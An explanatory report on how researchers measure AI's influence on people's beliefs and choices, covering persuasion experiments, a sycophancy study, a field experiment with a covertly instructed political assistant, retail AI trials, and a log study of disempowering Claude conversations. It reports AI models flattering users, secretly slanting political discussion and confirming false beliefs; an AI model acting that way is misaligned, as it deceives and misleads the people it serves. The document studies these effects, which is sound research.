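Research on why AI persuades people can have trouble isolating the feature responsible. In the study with debaters, conversations with the AI contained about 37 checkable factual claims. Limiting the AI's speed and message length cut this to about 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. People were randomly assigned to the restricted AI, so the restriction caused the reduction. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims also predicted the persuasive effect very well. However, the number of claims was not assigned directly, and the restricted AI differed in other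 ways. People found it more human and felt less well understood by it. The smaller number of claims is a plausible explanation for the weaker effect, but the experiment did not isolate it.

Randomly assigning people to AI messages with or without a particular feature can show more clearly whether that feature adds influence. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI message with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive messages meant to make people think. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. If this holds more widely, a well-written paragraph would have some of the influence that researchers attribute to conversation with AI.

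### How far people move toward the advice

When a decision is a number, researchers can calculate how much weight each person gave to the advice. Suppose a woman guesses that a bicycle repair will cost $100. A chatbot's estimate is $160, and she settles on $130. The formula is:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. She moved 30 toward advice that was 60 away, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

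The measure can misstate how advice affects a decision. Because it uses absolute values, she would also score 0.5 if she had distrusted the chatbot and lowered her guess to $70. If the chatbot had agreed with her first guess, the formula would divide by zero, even though the agreement might have made her confident enough to book the repair. People also revise estimates without any advice. If a control group that simply guessed twice moved from $100 to $112 on average, only $18 of her $30 increase would exceed the typical change without advice, and the weight would fall to 0.3.

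Many decisions are choices between categories, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) collected more than a dozen measures for such cases. They applied their own measures to four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of decisions.

High agreement can come about with little influence. Imagine 100 scans on which a doctor makes a diagnosis, sees the AI's and then decides. They agree from the start on 70. Of the 30 on which they differ, the doctor switches to the AI's diagnosis on 9. Three common measures then give very different results:

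- The agreement rate is 79%, because the doctor's final diagnosis matches the AI's on 79 scans.
- The switch rate is 30%, or 9 of the 30 disagreements.
- The share of all decisions that changed is 9%.

Only the 9% resembles gross influence, and even that assumes that the doctor would never have changed a diagnosis on a second look.

Campagner and colleagues also examine whether the changes were improvements. Their index of AI's influence on the quality of decisions was highest for X-rays, at 0.27. For MRI scans, they found a score of 6.94 for self-anchoring, the tendency to stick to one's first judgment, which they considered strong. One of their formulas divides the odds that a doctor wrongly keeps a diagnosis by the odds that a doctor rightly gives one up for the AI's. If the score comes from that formula, doctors wrongly refused the AI's help much more often than they benefited from it.

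### When choices converge

When opposite changes cancel out in an average, researchers may still find them by comparing groups. Suppose people divide $10 between themselves and a stranger, and half are leaning toward a small gift and half toward a large one:

| | Average gift without AI | Average gift with AI |
|---|---|---|
| People leaning toward a small gift | $2 | $3 |
| People leaning toward a large gift | $6 | $5 |
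| Everyone | $4 | $4 |
| Gap between the two groups | $4 | $2 |

The average effect is zero, even though the AI has halved the difference between the groups. Researchers can see that reduction only if they ask people beforehand which way they are leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked for this kind of influence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks chosen at random from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. After reading a task, people said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with the user.

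Even the ordinary model was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to bring up an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The chats still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 SD, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that such advice would push users further in the direction they already favored.

The sycophantic model still mentioned facts and some counterarguments, which may have mattered more than its flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary model were 0.12 SD more accurate. This also makes it less likely that the chats merely confused people. Confusion would narrow the gap too, since random choices don't depend on a person's leaning, but it would not improve accuracy. Time spent chatting was unrelated to convergence, so extra time to think doesn't seem to explain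 it either.

The more sycophantic model narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one, but it didn't widen it compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect an AI to flatter them and discount what it tells them. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than other participants.

The effect varied by task. Even by a lenient statistical standard, the gap narrowed in only 10 of the 30 tasks and widened in one. The results for the other 19 were unclear. The gap is also a difference between group averages, so it would not show that the AI had encouraged one person to go further in the direction she was already leaning if most of her group had moved the other way.

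## Field experiments in everyday use

When researchers assign people to receive AI advice, they make sure the conversation covers the topic they are studying. In everyday use, people might ask a chatbot about recipes or spreadsheets and never raise that topic. A field experiment still assigns people at random but lets them use the AI for their own purposes, so its result also reflects conversations unrelated to the topic.

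In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) suggests that AI's ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real-world influence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world, where there is no evidence of it. That absence is only weak evidence against real-world persuasion, because people seldom name a chatbot as the reason for a vote. A week after Tadepalli's post, three researchers at Columbia and Yale published an experiment that measured AI's persuasive effect directly.

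### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built an AI assistant for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, file uploads and a voice mode. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants used the assistant for paid tasks, such as planning a trip, to get used to it. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

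On August 4, 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- The control group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks.
- The covert group (1,422 people) had an assistant with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. When a conversation offered a natural opening, the assistant was to bring up the policy in passing and favor the side the person disagreed with.
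- The overt group (632 people) kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation, inside the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into talk about jobs or money. They paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations on any subject. They noted in the consent form that participants might encounter persuasive information.

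In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, and the researchers scored the answers so that positive scores meant movement toward the side the AI had argued for. About 81% of each group responded, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
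| 95% confidence interval | −0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Effect on support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The confidence interval for the covert effect on opinion, meaning the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, starts at zero. Velez and colleagues call the effect statistically significant because they had registered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement toward the side argued. The effect is borderline by the more common two-sided standard, and they detected no effect in any of their seven weekly surveys.

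Weighted by group size, the net shift in support for basic income was less than 0.01 SD, rather than 0.034 SD. The assistant argued against the policy with 903 people and for it with 519, so the movements largely cancelled out. Opponents moved 0.057 SD toward basic income and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. The researchers could detect the movement in both directions only because they knew which side the assistant had taken with each person.

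### How many people the argument reached

The assistant had far fewer chances to argue than the researchers had expected. The covert group held 92,308 conversations, which works out like this for each person:

| Conversations per person in the covert group | Number |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 65 |
| Conversations with an opening for basic income | about 18 |
| Conversations in which the assistant mentioned it | 2.2 |
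| Conversations in which the assistant argued the assigned side | 1.2 |

The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The share eventually reached 60%, which they estimate would have taken 11 more weeks without these changes.

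The assistant would have had even fewer opportunities with other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. People also seldom discuss politics with commercial assistants.

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the person received the planned treatment. It includes the 40% who never saw a mention of basic income. This is the relevant figure for a company wondering what a covert instruction would achieve.

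A researcher who wants to know how much the argument moved the people it reached needs the complier average causal effect. This is the average effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it:

complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ rise in the share of people who received the treatment

Velez and colleagues counted people as treated if the assistant had argued its assigned side with them at least once. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised this share by 51 percentage points. The complier effect is therefore 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.067 SD. (The paper gives 0.068, presumably from unrounded numbers, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.)

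The division relies on two assumptions. One is the exclusion restriction, which holds that assignment can change opinions only through the treatment that the researchers counted. Some people saw a mention of basic income in which the assistant did not clearly take its assigned side. If those mentions also changed opinions, the formula wrongly attributes that change to the people counted as treated. Counting every mention as treatment would give 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or 0.057 SD.

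The other assumption, monotonicity, is that being in the covert group kept no one from encountering the argument. It is safe here because the ordinary assistant argued the relevant side to fewer than 1% of the control group.

### Why low exposure explains only part of the gap

If exposure were the only difference between the covert and overt groups, everyone the covert argument reached would have moved by about 0.36 SD. The intent-to-treat effect would then have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. The measured effect was a fifth of that, and the top of its confidence interval was 0.069 SD. Adjusting for exposure therefore reduces the gap from about tenfold to about fivefold.

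More exposure did not lead to more persuasion either. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many opportunities for persuasion each person would later give the assistant. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more.

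Each covert argument appears to have been weak. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. When the assistant argued against the policy, it often acknowledged the benefits first. That may be why the covert assistant moved supporters less than opponents, while the overt chatbot moved supporters more than opponents (0.42 SD against 0.22).

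Timing also favored the overt conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it, while the last covert argument could have been weeks earlier. Among people who had given the assistant an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.099 SD and the complier effect was 0.14 SD. The intent-to-treat effect was 0.059 SD for openings within the previous seven days. These people were not a random subset, since those who discuss the economy on a given day may differ from those who don't. Still, we would expect this pattern if the effect of a passing remark fades quickly.

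An earlier test on the same platform suggests how fast such effects fade. During the four weeks of familiarization, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, so a hidden instruction can change opinions when people actually discuss the subject. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks.

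If the overt argument about basic income faded at the same rate, its effect would have been about 0.21 SD after three weeks and 0.06 SD after nine. The second figure is close to the covert effect on the people it reached. This is a rough guess because the two subjects differ. The researchers had planned to check with another survey four weeks after the first but canceled it because the covert effect was so small. Part of the tenfold gap may come from comparing a fresh effect with one that had already faded.

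### What the result covers

The covert instruction made people like the assistant less. The covert group was 0.113 SD less willing than the control group to keep using it (interval 0.032 to 0.195), and their willingness to recommend it to a friend was lower by the same amount. They were also more likely to call it biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them. The instruction changed people's opinion of the assistant about three times as much as their opinion of basic income.

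They still sent about as many messages as the control group. But the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week, so the experiment can't show how many ordinary users would have left.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies. In support of this, the effect they found was small even though they chose an issue on which opinions move easily, paid people to chat, and added prompts about the economy. But their evidence is weaker because the instruction was restrained, they did not train the models to be more persuasive, and participants had used the assistant for only four weeks. A company willing to have its assistant argue more often could reach more people, though those people would probably notice sooner.

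The conclusion is strongest for the case the experiment tested, in which a company quietly slants an assistant on one subject. It applies much less to voters like Adam Johnson, who chose the topic himself and read the answers while looking for help with a pending decision. He was fully exposed to the answers, so his case is more like the overt conversation, although the chatbot wasn't trying to change his mind.

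The assistant also argued against each person's existing view, or for a randomly chosen side with the few people who were neutral. So the experiment can't measure influence that makes people surer of what they already think, which is the kind Rafael Batista worried about.

Familiarity could also matter over a longer period. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. People's self-reported readiness to act on its suggestions rose by about 0.08 SD per session, whether or not the AI had personal information about them. In the first session, people whose AI had instructions to personalize its replies were less ready to act on its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD.

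However, Akbulut and colleagues did not record what anyone later did about a relationship. Their closest measure of behavior was the number of AI-suggested uses for a household object that people accepted. They also assigned the topics, and because they had no group without an AI, the rising scores could partly reflect people answering the same questions every day. In the basic income experiment, the weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew with use.

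### Help at the moment of purchase

Field experiments on shopping have found clearer effects. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven experiments that a large cross-border online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. They had detailed purchase records for five. The conversion rate is the share of people (or, for the ads, of products) with at least one purchase during the experiment.

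| What the AI did | What the control group got | Sample | Change in conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A notice that customer service was unavailable | 44,614 shoppers who had asked for help | +21.7% (1.3 points) |
| Interpreted and translated searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | 1.8 million shoppers | +1.2% (0.10 points) |
| Wrote product descriptions to add to the existing ones | The existing descriptions, if any | 4.8 million shoppers | +1.3% (0.06 points) |
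| Wrote millions of different marketing messages for phones | About 2,000 standard messages | 13.7 million shoppers | +3.0% (0.005 points) |
| Rewrote product titles for Google ads | The sellers' titles | 1.2 million products | −2.3% (could be chance) |

The other two experiments concerned payment disputes and translated customer-service chats, and the company supplied only summary results for them.

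The relative increases range from about 1% to 22%, but most of the absolute increases are tiny. The 3% increase for marketing messages amounts to about 5 extra buyers per 100,000 people. Three of the four increases are smaller in percentage points than the 1-point covert effect on support for basic income, and that effect could easily be zero. The retailer could detect such small increases because it had millions of customers.

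The chatbot had the only large effect, much of it because the control group got no help at all. About 6.0% of the control group, who got only the notice, bought something, compared with 7.3% of shoppers who got the chatbot. The difference implies that at least 18% of the chatbot group's buyers would not have bought without it during those two months. Fang and colleagues also found that the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Shoppers who had the chatbot with a human in reserve spent 11.5% more than those who had only human agents, but that difference was not statistically significant.

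The sample also included only people who had asked a question, much as the overt conversation guaranteed a discussion of basic income. Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the AI applications together bring in $4.63 to $5.18 per consumer per year. The chatbot contributes $1.31 to $1.64 of this, assuming a typical consumer asks such a question about every two months. If most customers never ask one, the chatbot's contribution per consumer is much lower.

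The experiment with marketing messages had the same problem of partial exposure as the one on basic income. Only about 40% of the treatment group received AI-written messages. The intent-to-treat effect on spending was 1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. Dividing it by 0.40 gives an effect of 4% for people who received the AI-written messages, assuming that they were selected at random from the treatment group.

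Dividing a percentage increase by the share of people reached can give a badly wrong estimate when people choose whether to use the AI. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 websites in which offering visitors a sales chatbot called Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0%. Of the visitors offered Javo, 8.07% sent it a message. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an increase of 124% among people who used the chatbot, which Tannenbaum prints but warns is not a complier effect. Tannenbaum runs the company that operates Javo, and the paper reports neither registration nor independent statistical review, so its results need outside confirmation.

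Suppose the average visitor spends $1 without the chatbot, so that offering it adds about 10 cents per visitor. If all of that comes from the 8% who use it, each of them spends about $1.24 more. This is a 124% increase only if they would otherwise have spent $1. People who write to a sales chatbot are probably more interested in buying than the average visitor. If they would have spent $5 anyway, the increase is about 25%. The calculation also attributes the whole increase to people who sent a message, even though other visitors also saw the chatbot's greeting.

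Tannenbaum also reports that Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than a general-purpose AI model in the same chat window. Together with Javo's 10.0% gain over no chatbot, this implies that the general-purpose model earned roughly 6% less than no chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with the large gain from the online retailer's chatbot.

A survey would have missed most of the influence in the retailer's experiments. When the AI interpreted the search terms of a shopper in Poland, she saw a list of products and no sign of the AI. If asked whether AI had played any part in her purchase, she would wrongly say no, however good her memory and introspection were.

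The extra purchases don't seem to have been mistakes. Return rates did not rise in any experiment with data on returns, and they fell by 3.9% for the product descriptions and 11.4% for the marketing messages. Fang and colleagues also found no increase in spending per buyer, so the AI raised sales by bringing in more buyers. Some of those buyers may only have bought earlier, since in an experiment that lasts a week or nine days, a purchase brought forward from next month looks like an extra one. One of the researchers was an employee of the retailer and two were consultants for it.

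The contrast with basic income is partly in timing. The retailer's AI reached people while they were choosing a product, and they could act on its help within minutes. The covert assistant's remark came during a conversation about something else, sometimes weeks before the survey. The larger effect among people with a recent opening fits an explanation based on timing. But the AIs also had different purposes, since the retailer's AI helped shoppers find or understand what they were already looking for, while the covert assistant argued against what people believed. An experiment could separate timing from purpose by randomly varying when the same helpful or persuasive message arrives, but none of these did.

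### What an experiment with a commercial assistant would need

The retailer and The Washington Post could run field experiments because they controlled their own websites. Outside researchers can't change what ChatGPT or Google shows to a random half of its users. In Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, two researchers say the best approach would be to work with the platform and test millions of users. They believe Google must have run such tests internally, but they had no access to the platform themselves.

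Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, registered an experiment in which a Chrome extension hides Google's AI summaries for some users and leaves them in place for others. More than 1,000 people installed it in early 2026, and the researchers followed them for two weeks. According to their article in ProMarket, the appearance of a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the share of searches without any click by 34.5%.

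In the browsing data from Chapekis and colleagues, which had no random assignment, people clicked 47% less often on pages with a summary than on pages without one. The experiment used a slightly different measure, but it suggests that the summaries caused most of that gap.

A browser extension can hide a summary on one computer, but the same person may see summaries on a phone. The effect on clicks also doesn't show whether people made different decisions, such as buying a different product.

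A company that ran the experiment itself could assign versions by account, so that each person would get the same one on every device for months. The Washington Post assigned versions by browser cookie, which doesn't follow a reader from a laptop to a phone. The company could easily compare two versions of its assistant, such as one that recommends particular products and one that only describes them. Finding out what people would decide with no assistant is harder, because users who lost access would probably go to a competitor.

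Researchers could offer a free subscription to a random half of a group of people who don't use an assistant. The difference between the two halves' decisions would give the effect of the offer, known as the intent-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the increase in use caused by the offer would give the complier effect, which would apply only to people whom the offer persuaded to start.

The researchers would then need a record of decisions that doesn't depend on the assistant, such as shops' sales records. State voter files show who voted, so researchers could use them to measure turnout, but they would have to ask people whom they voted for. They would also need conversation logs to establish who received relevant advice. Velez and colleagues fixed their method for classifying messages before applying it, so they couldn't adjust the definition of exposure to suit the results.

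Paying people to chat would defeat part of the purpose, because it changes how often they use the assistant. Researchers could pay for surveys instead, and repeat them some weeks after the experiment ends to see whether an effect lasts. With a widely used assistant, they could recruit enough users to detect effects as small as the one on basic income, which was barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 3,160 people.

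Consent is a harder problem when one version contains a covert argument. Users must know they are in a study, and knowing that the AI may try to persuade them could make them wary. Comparing two honest versions, such as one that volunteers recommendations and one that waits for a request, would require much less concealment. The company should also register the analysis in advance and let outsiders run it, since the company may profit from a particular result.

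## What conversation logs can show

Velez and colleagues could count every mention of basic income because they ran the assistant themselves. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini hold the same kind of record for many millions of people who never joined a study. These conversation logs contain what users and the AI system wrote to each other, so they don't depend on anyone's memory, and researchers don't have to pay anyone to chat. But a log covers only the conversation, which usually ends before the user makes a decision.

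Robert Siebelink, a voter in Corona, California, had 61 candidates for governor to choose from in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he uploaded his ballot to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked which candidates best matched his values. A log of that conversation would show his question and Claude's suggestions, but not how he voted.

### From conversations to totals

Nobody could read millions of such conversations, and reading even a few would invade the users' privacy. Anthropic has a language model do the reading, with a tool once called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how it works. A typical study goes like this:

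1. The company draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
2. Claude reads each one and answers questions that the researchers wrote. For Siebelink's conversation, the answer to "Does the user ask whom to vote for?" would be yes.
3. The researchers compare Claude's answers with labels that people gave to a smaller set of conversations.
4. Software groups Claude's free-text answers by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group, called a cluster.
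5. The company drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and releases only counts and descriptions.

Nobody sees the sampled conversations, so the human labelers work on other conversations, such as ones that users sent to the company with a rating.

Clusters are a poor basis for percentages. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the tool puts each conversation in only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, cover several topics. Anthropic advises researchers to calculate percentages from questions with fixed answers and to use the clusters for description.

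The wording of a question matters as much in analyzing conversation logs as in a survey. If researchers asked "How did the AI influence this user's decision?" about every conversation, they would find influence everywhere, because Claude gives an answer even when nothing in the text supports one. The question needs an option such as "no sign of influence". The tool's instructions also favor clusters that clearly describe harm, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice".

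### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues applied this method to 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as AI moving a person toward false beliefs, value judgments that are not really the person's own, or actions that conflict with the person's values.

Anthropic illustrates the three kinds of distortion with someone deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might give her a wrong idea of how well she would suit other roles (reality distortion). She might start to value titles and pay above the creative work she cares about (value judgment distortion). Or she might send a cover letter written by Claude that leaves out her real motives (action distortion).

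A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was one that could lead to it. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed about 93% of the conversations as irrelevant, for example because they were purely technical. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 from none to severe.

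| Potential for | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion was the rarest of the three kinds of distortion at the severe level but the most common at the two milder levels, so their ranking depends on the severity cutoff. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Personal relationships were the most common subject of action distortion, followed by careers.

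These are not rates of influence, because the study leaves out nearly all helpful influence on decisions, which may well be most of the influence. For example, if Claude correctly tells a shopper that a watch is waterproof and she buys it for that reason, the rating should be "none", because her belief is accurate and the purchase suits her. The study also counts conversations that could have distorted a decision but didn't.

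The researchers then looked for signs that users had acted. Action distortion had apparently occurred in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. Typically, someone had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then come back and expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Reality distortion had apparently occurred in 0.048%, or about 720. In these cases people accepted a false belief, and some canceled subscriptions or ended relationships because of it. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The researchers found no completed cases of value judgment distortion.

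The researchers regard these rates as probable lower bounds. But they refined the labeling instructions on only a handful of confirmed examples, and any false positives would push the rates up.

To gauge users' opinions, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently acted on a distorted belief, but well below average when they had taken an action that didn't fit their values.

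Part of that contrast comes from the labels. The main evidence of a distorted action is the user's regret, and a person who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The evidence of a distorted belief includes remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. Even so, these results suggest that a company can't rely on user ratings to find people its chatbot has misled.

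In the same rated conversations, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the chatbot changed, whether people grew more willing to discuss private matters, or whether different people started leaving ratings.

### Rare cases and false alarms

A labeling model can be right almost every time and still produce a list made up mostly of mistakes, if what it is looking for is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 6,000 is a real case. The model catches 95% of real cases, a figure called its sensitivity, and correctly passes over 99.9% of the rest, its specificity. In 6 million conversations, the results would be:

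| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other conversations | 5,999 | 5,993,001 | 5,999,000 |
| Total | 6,949 | 5,993,051 | 6,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 6,949 flagged conversations, or 14%, are real cases. A researcher who counted every flagged conversation as a real case would report a rate of about 1 in 860, seven times the true rate.

She could correct the rate if she knew the specificity exactly, but a tiny error in the specificity would change the corrected rate a lot. If she believed the specificity was 99.92% when it was actually 99.9%, her corrected rate would be about 1 in 2,650, still more than twice the true rate. People would have to label roughly 100,000 conversations by hand to tell those two specificities apart.

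The actual labeling of severe action distortion must have had a lower false alarm rate than in this example, because a model that wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 1,000 could not have found a rate as low as 1 in 6,000. The first screening helps by leaving far fewer conversations to mislabel. If Opus had wrongly rated 0.1% of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe, about 110 of the roughly 250 it found would be false alarms, and a little over half would be real. The screening also loses real cases, and in a test on 5,000 rated conversations it removed about 12% of those with a moderate or severe rating on any of the study's measures.

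*Who's in Charge?* checked Opus's ratings against human judgment on 50 conversations, each labeled on seven measures. Opus chose the same level as the human labeler 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. One-level errors matter because moderate cases of action distortion are about 50 times as common as severe ones. If Opus had rated 2% of the moderate cases one level too high, those errors would account for the entire severe rate. It might also have rated some severe cases too low. The rates of 1 in 1,300, 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000 are best read as orders of magnitude, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise.

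Clustering labeled conversations can reveal mistakes that a count would hide. One label was meant for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but the second-largest cluster under that label consisted of users who did the reverse and had Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant.

### How many people ask about voting

Anthropic has published several figures on political use of Claude that differ by a factor of hundreds. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 US conversations from one week. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) gives the dates as September 21–27. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day, November 3.

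| Period | What counts | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2026 | Mainly about politics and public record | About 0.5% |
| Late September 2026 | Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September 2026 | Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September 2026 | Asks whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% |
| Election Day 2026 | Touches on politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
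| Election Day 2026 | Specifically about elections or voting | More than 5% |

The top row comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI and democracy that used Anthropic's Economic Index, a public dataset of totals by topic, month and state. The figure in the row below is more than eleven times as large. Some of that gap may be due to growing interest as the midterms approached, but "mainly about" is also a much stricter test than "touches on". A student's essay on housing policy touches on politics but may be counted as mainly homework.

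The 0.01% would be about 25 conversations in the sample, and even that is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, according to EconoTimes. Those 25 would be about 2% of the conversations on elections. Free Systems likewise found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation and more than a fifth in an analysis or summary. Anthropic labeled what the user asked for, while the Economic Index labels what Claude produced, so the two figures measure different things.

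Neither one puts an upper limit on how many votes AI influenced. Adam Johnson's conversation with ChatGPT, which may have decided his Senate vote, would probably count as an explanation. One reader of the Free Systems post suggested that information may influence voters more when they seek it out, since people tend to ask about things they are still unsure of.

September data is also a poor guide to November, because the share of conversations about elections rose about tenfold by Election Day. If requests for a recommendation had stayed at 2% of election conversations, they would have made up about 0.1% of all conversations that day. The true share may have been higher, because people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures, where they often have little other information.

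Free Systems used the primary calendar to measure how much an election increases political use of Claude. Eight states with congressional primaries in May had enough conversations to appear in the data for both April and May. In those states, the political share of conversations rose from about 0.4% to 0.5%. It barely changed in 22 states with later primaries, and comparing the two groups gives a rise of about 20%. With eight states, the rise could be due to chance, so Free Systems ran the same comparison for 210 topics. Only two rose more than politics. The real effect is probably larger, because searches for "primary election" had already increased by April in the states with May primaries. The comparison shows that primaries led more people to consult Claude about politics, but these data don't measure whether Claude's answers changed any votes.

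The share of conversations about a topic can also differ from the share of people who ask about it, as another reader of Free Systems objected. Suppose each user has 20 conversations a month and 0.5% of all conversations concern the election, or one for every ten users. If nobody has more than one, 10% of users have asked about the election. If those who ask have five each, only 2% have. Pew's finding that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information in October and Anthropic's figure of 0.51% of conversations can therefore both be right, though Pew asked about all chatbots, not just Anthropic's.

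The 2024 and 2026 shares can't show how much election use has grown, because they cover different sets of products. According to an entry in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, Anthropic put election use at less than 0.5% of all use in 2024, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election. Those shares cover all of Anthropic's products, including the access it sells to software developers, whose programs probably send few questions about candidates. The 2026 shares cover only the consumer service.

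ChatGPT would be the most valuable source because it has hundreds of millions of weekly users, but OpenAI's main statement on the subject, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), gives no comparable figure. The statement, updated two weeks before the midterms, describes the company's voting information, its ban on political advertising and its tests for bias. It says that people ask ChatGPT how to register and where to vote, but gives no share for those questions or for requests to recommend a candidate. Claude's figures can't substitute for ChatGPT's because Claude's users are unusually likely to be writing software.

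### What a log leaves out

The biggest gap in a log of Siebelink's conversation would be his vote. The log would contain his ballot, the values he described and the names Claude suggested, but he could have marked other names afterwards. Researchers can learn some of what shoppers do next by linking conversations to later browsing, but they can't trace a vote this way because ballots are secret.

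The log also can't show what he would have done without Claude. He told the newspaper he had felt overwhelmed by the prospect of researching so many candidates, so he might have voted for a name he recognized, followed a party's recommendations or skipped the race.

Some users state a leaning before they ask, as in "I'm thinking of voting for her, but what is her record on water?" If the same person ends with "then I'll go with him", the log records an apparent change of mind. A log has an advantage over a survey here because the user wrote down the earlier view before seeing the answer. The record doesn't depend on the user's memory, which the answer could alter, as it seems to have done for many people in the trolley experiment. But few users are likely to state both views, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A user who changes course may also have been persuaded by something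 other than the chatbot, such as a friend's message that arrived during the conversation.

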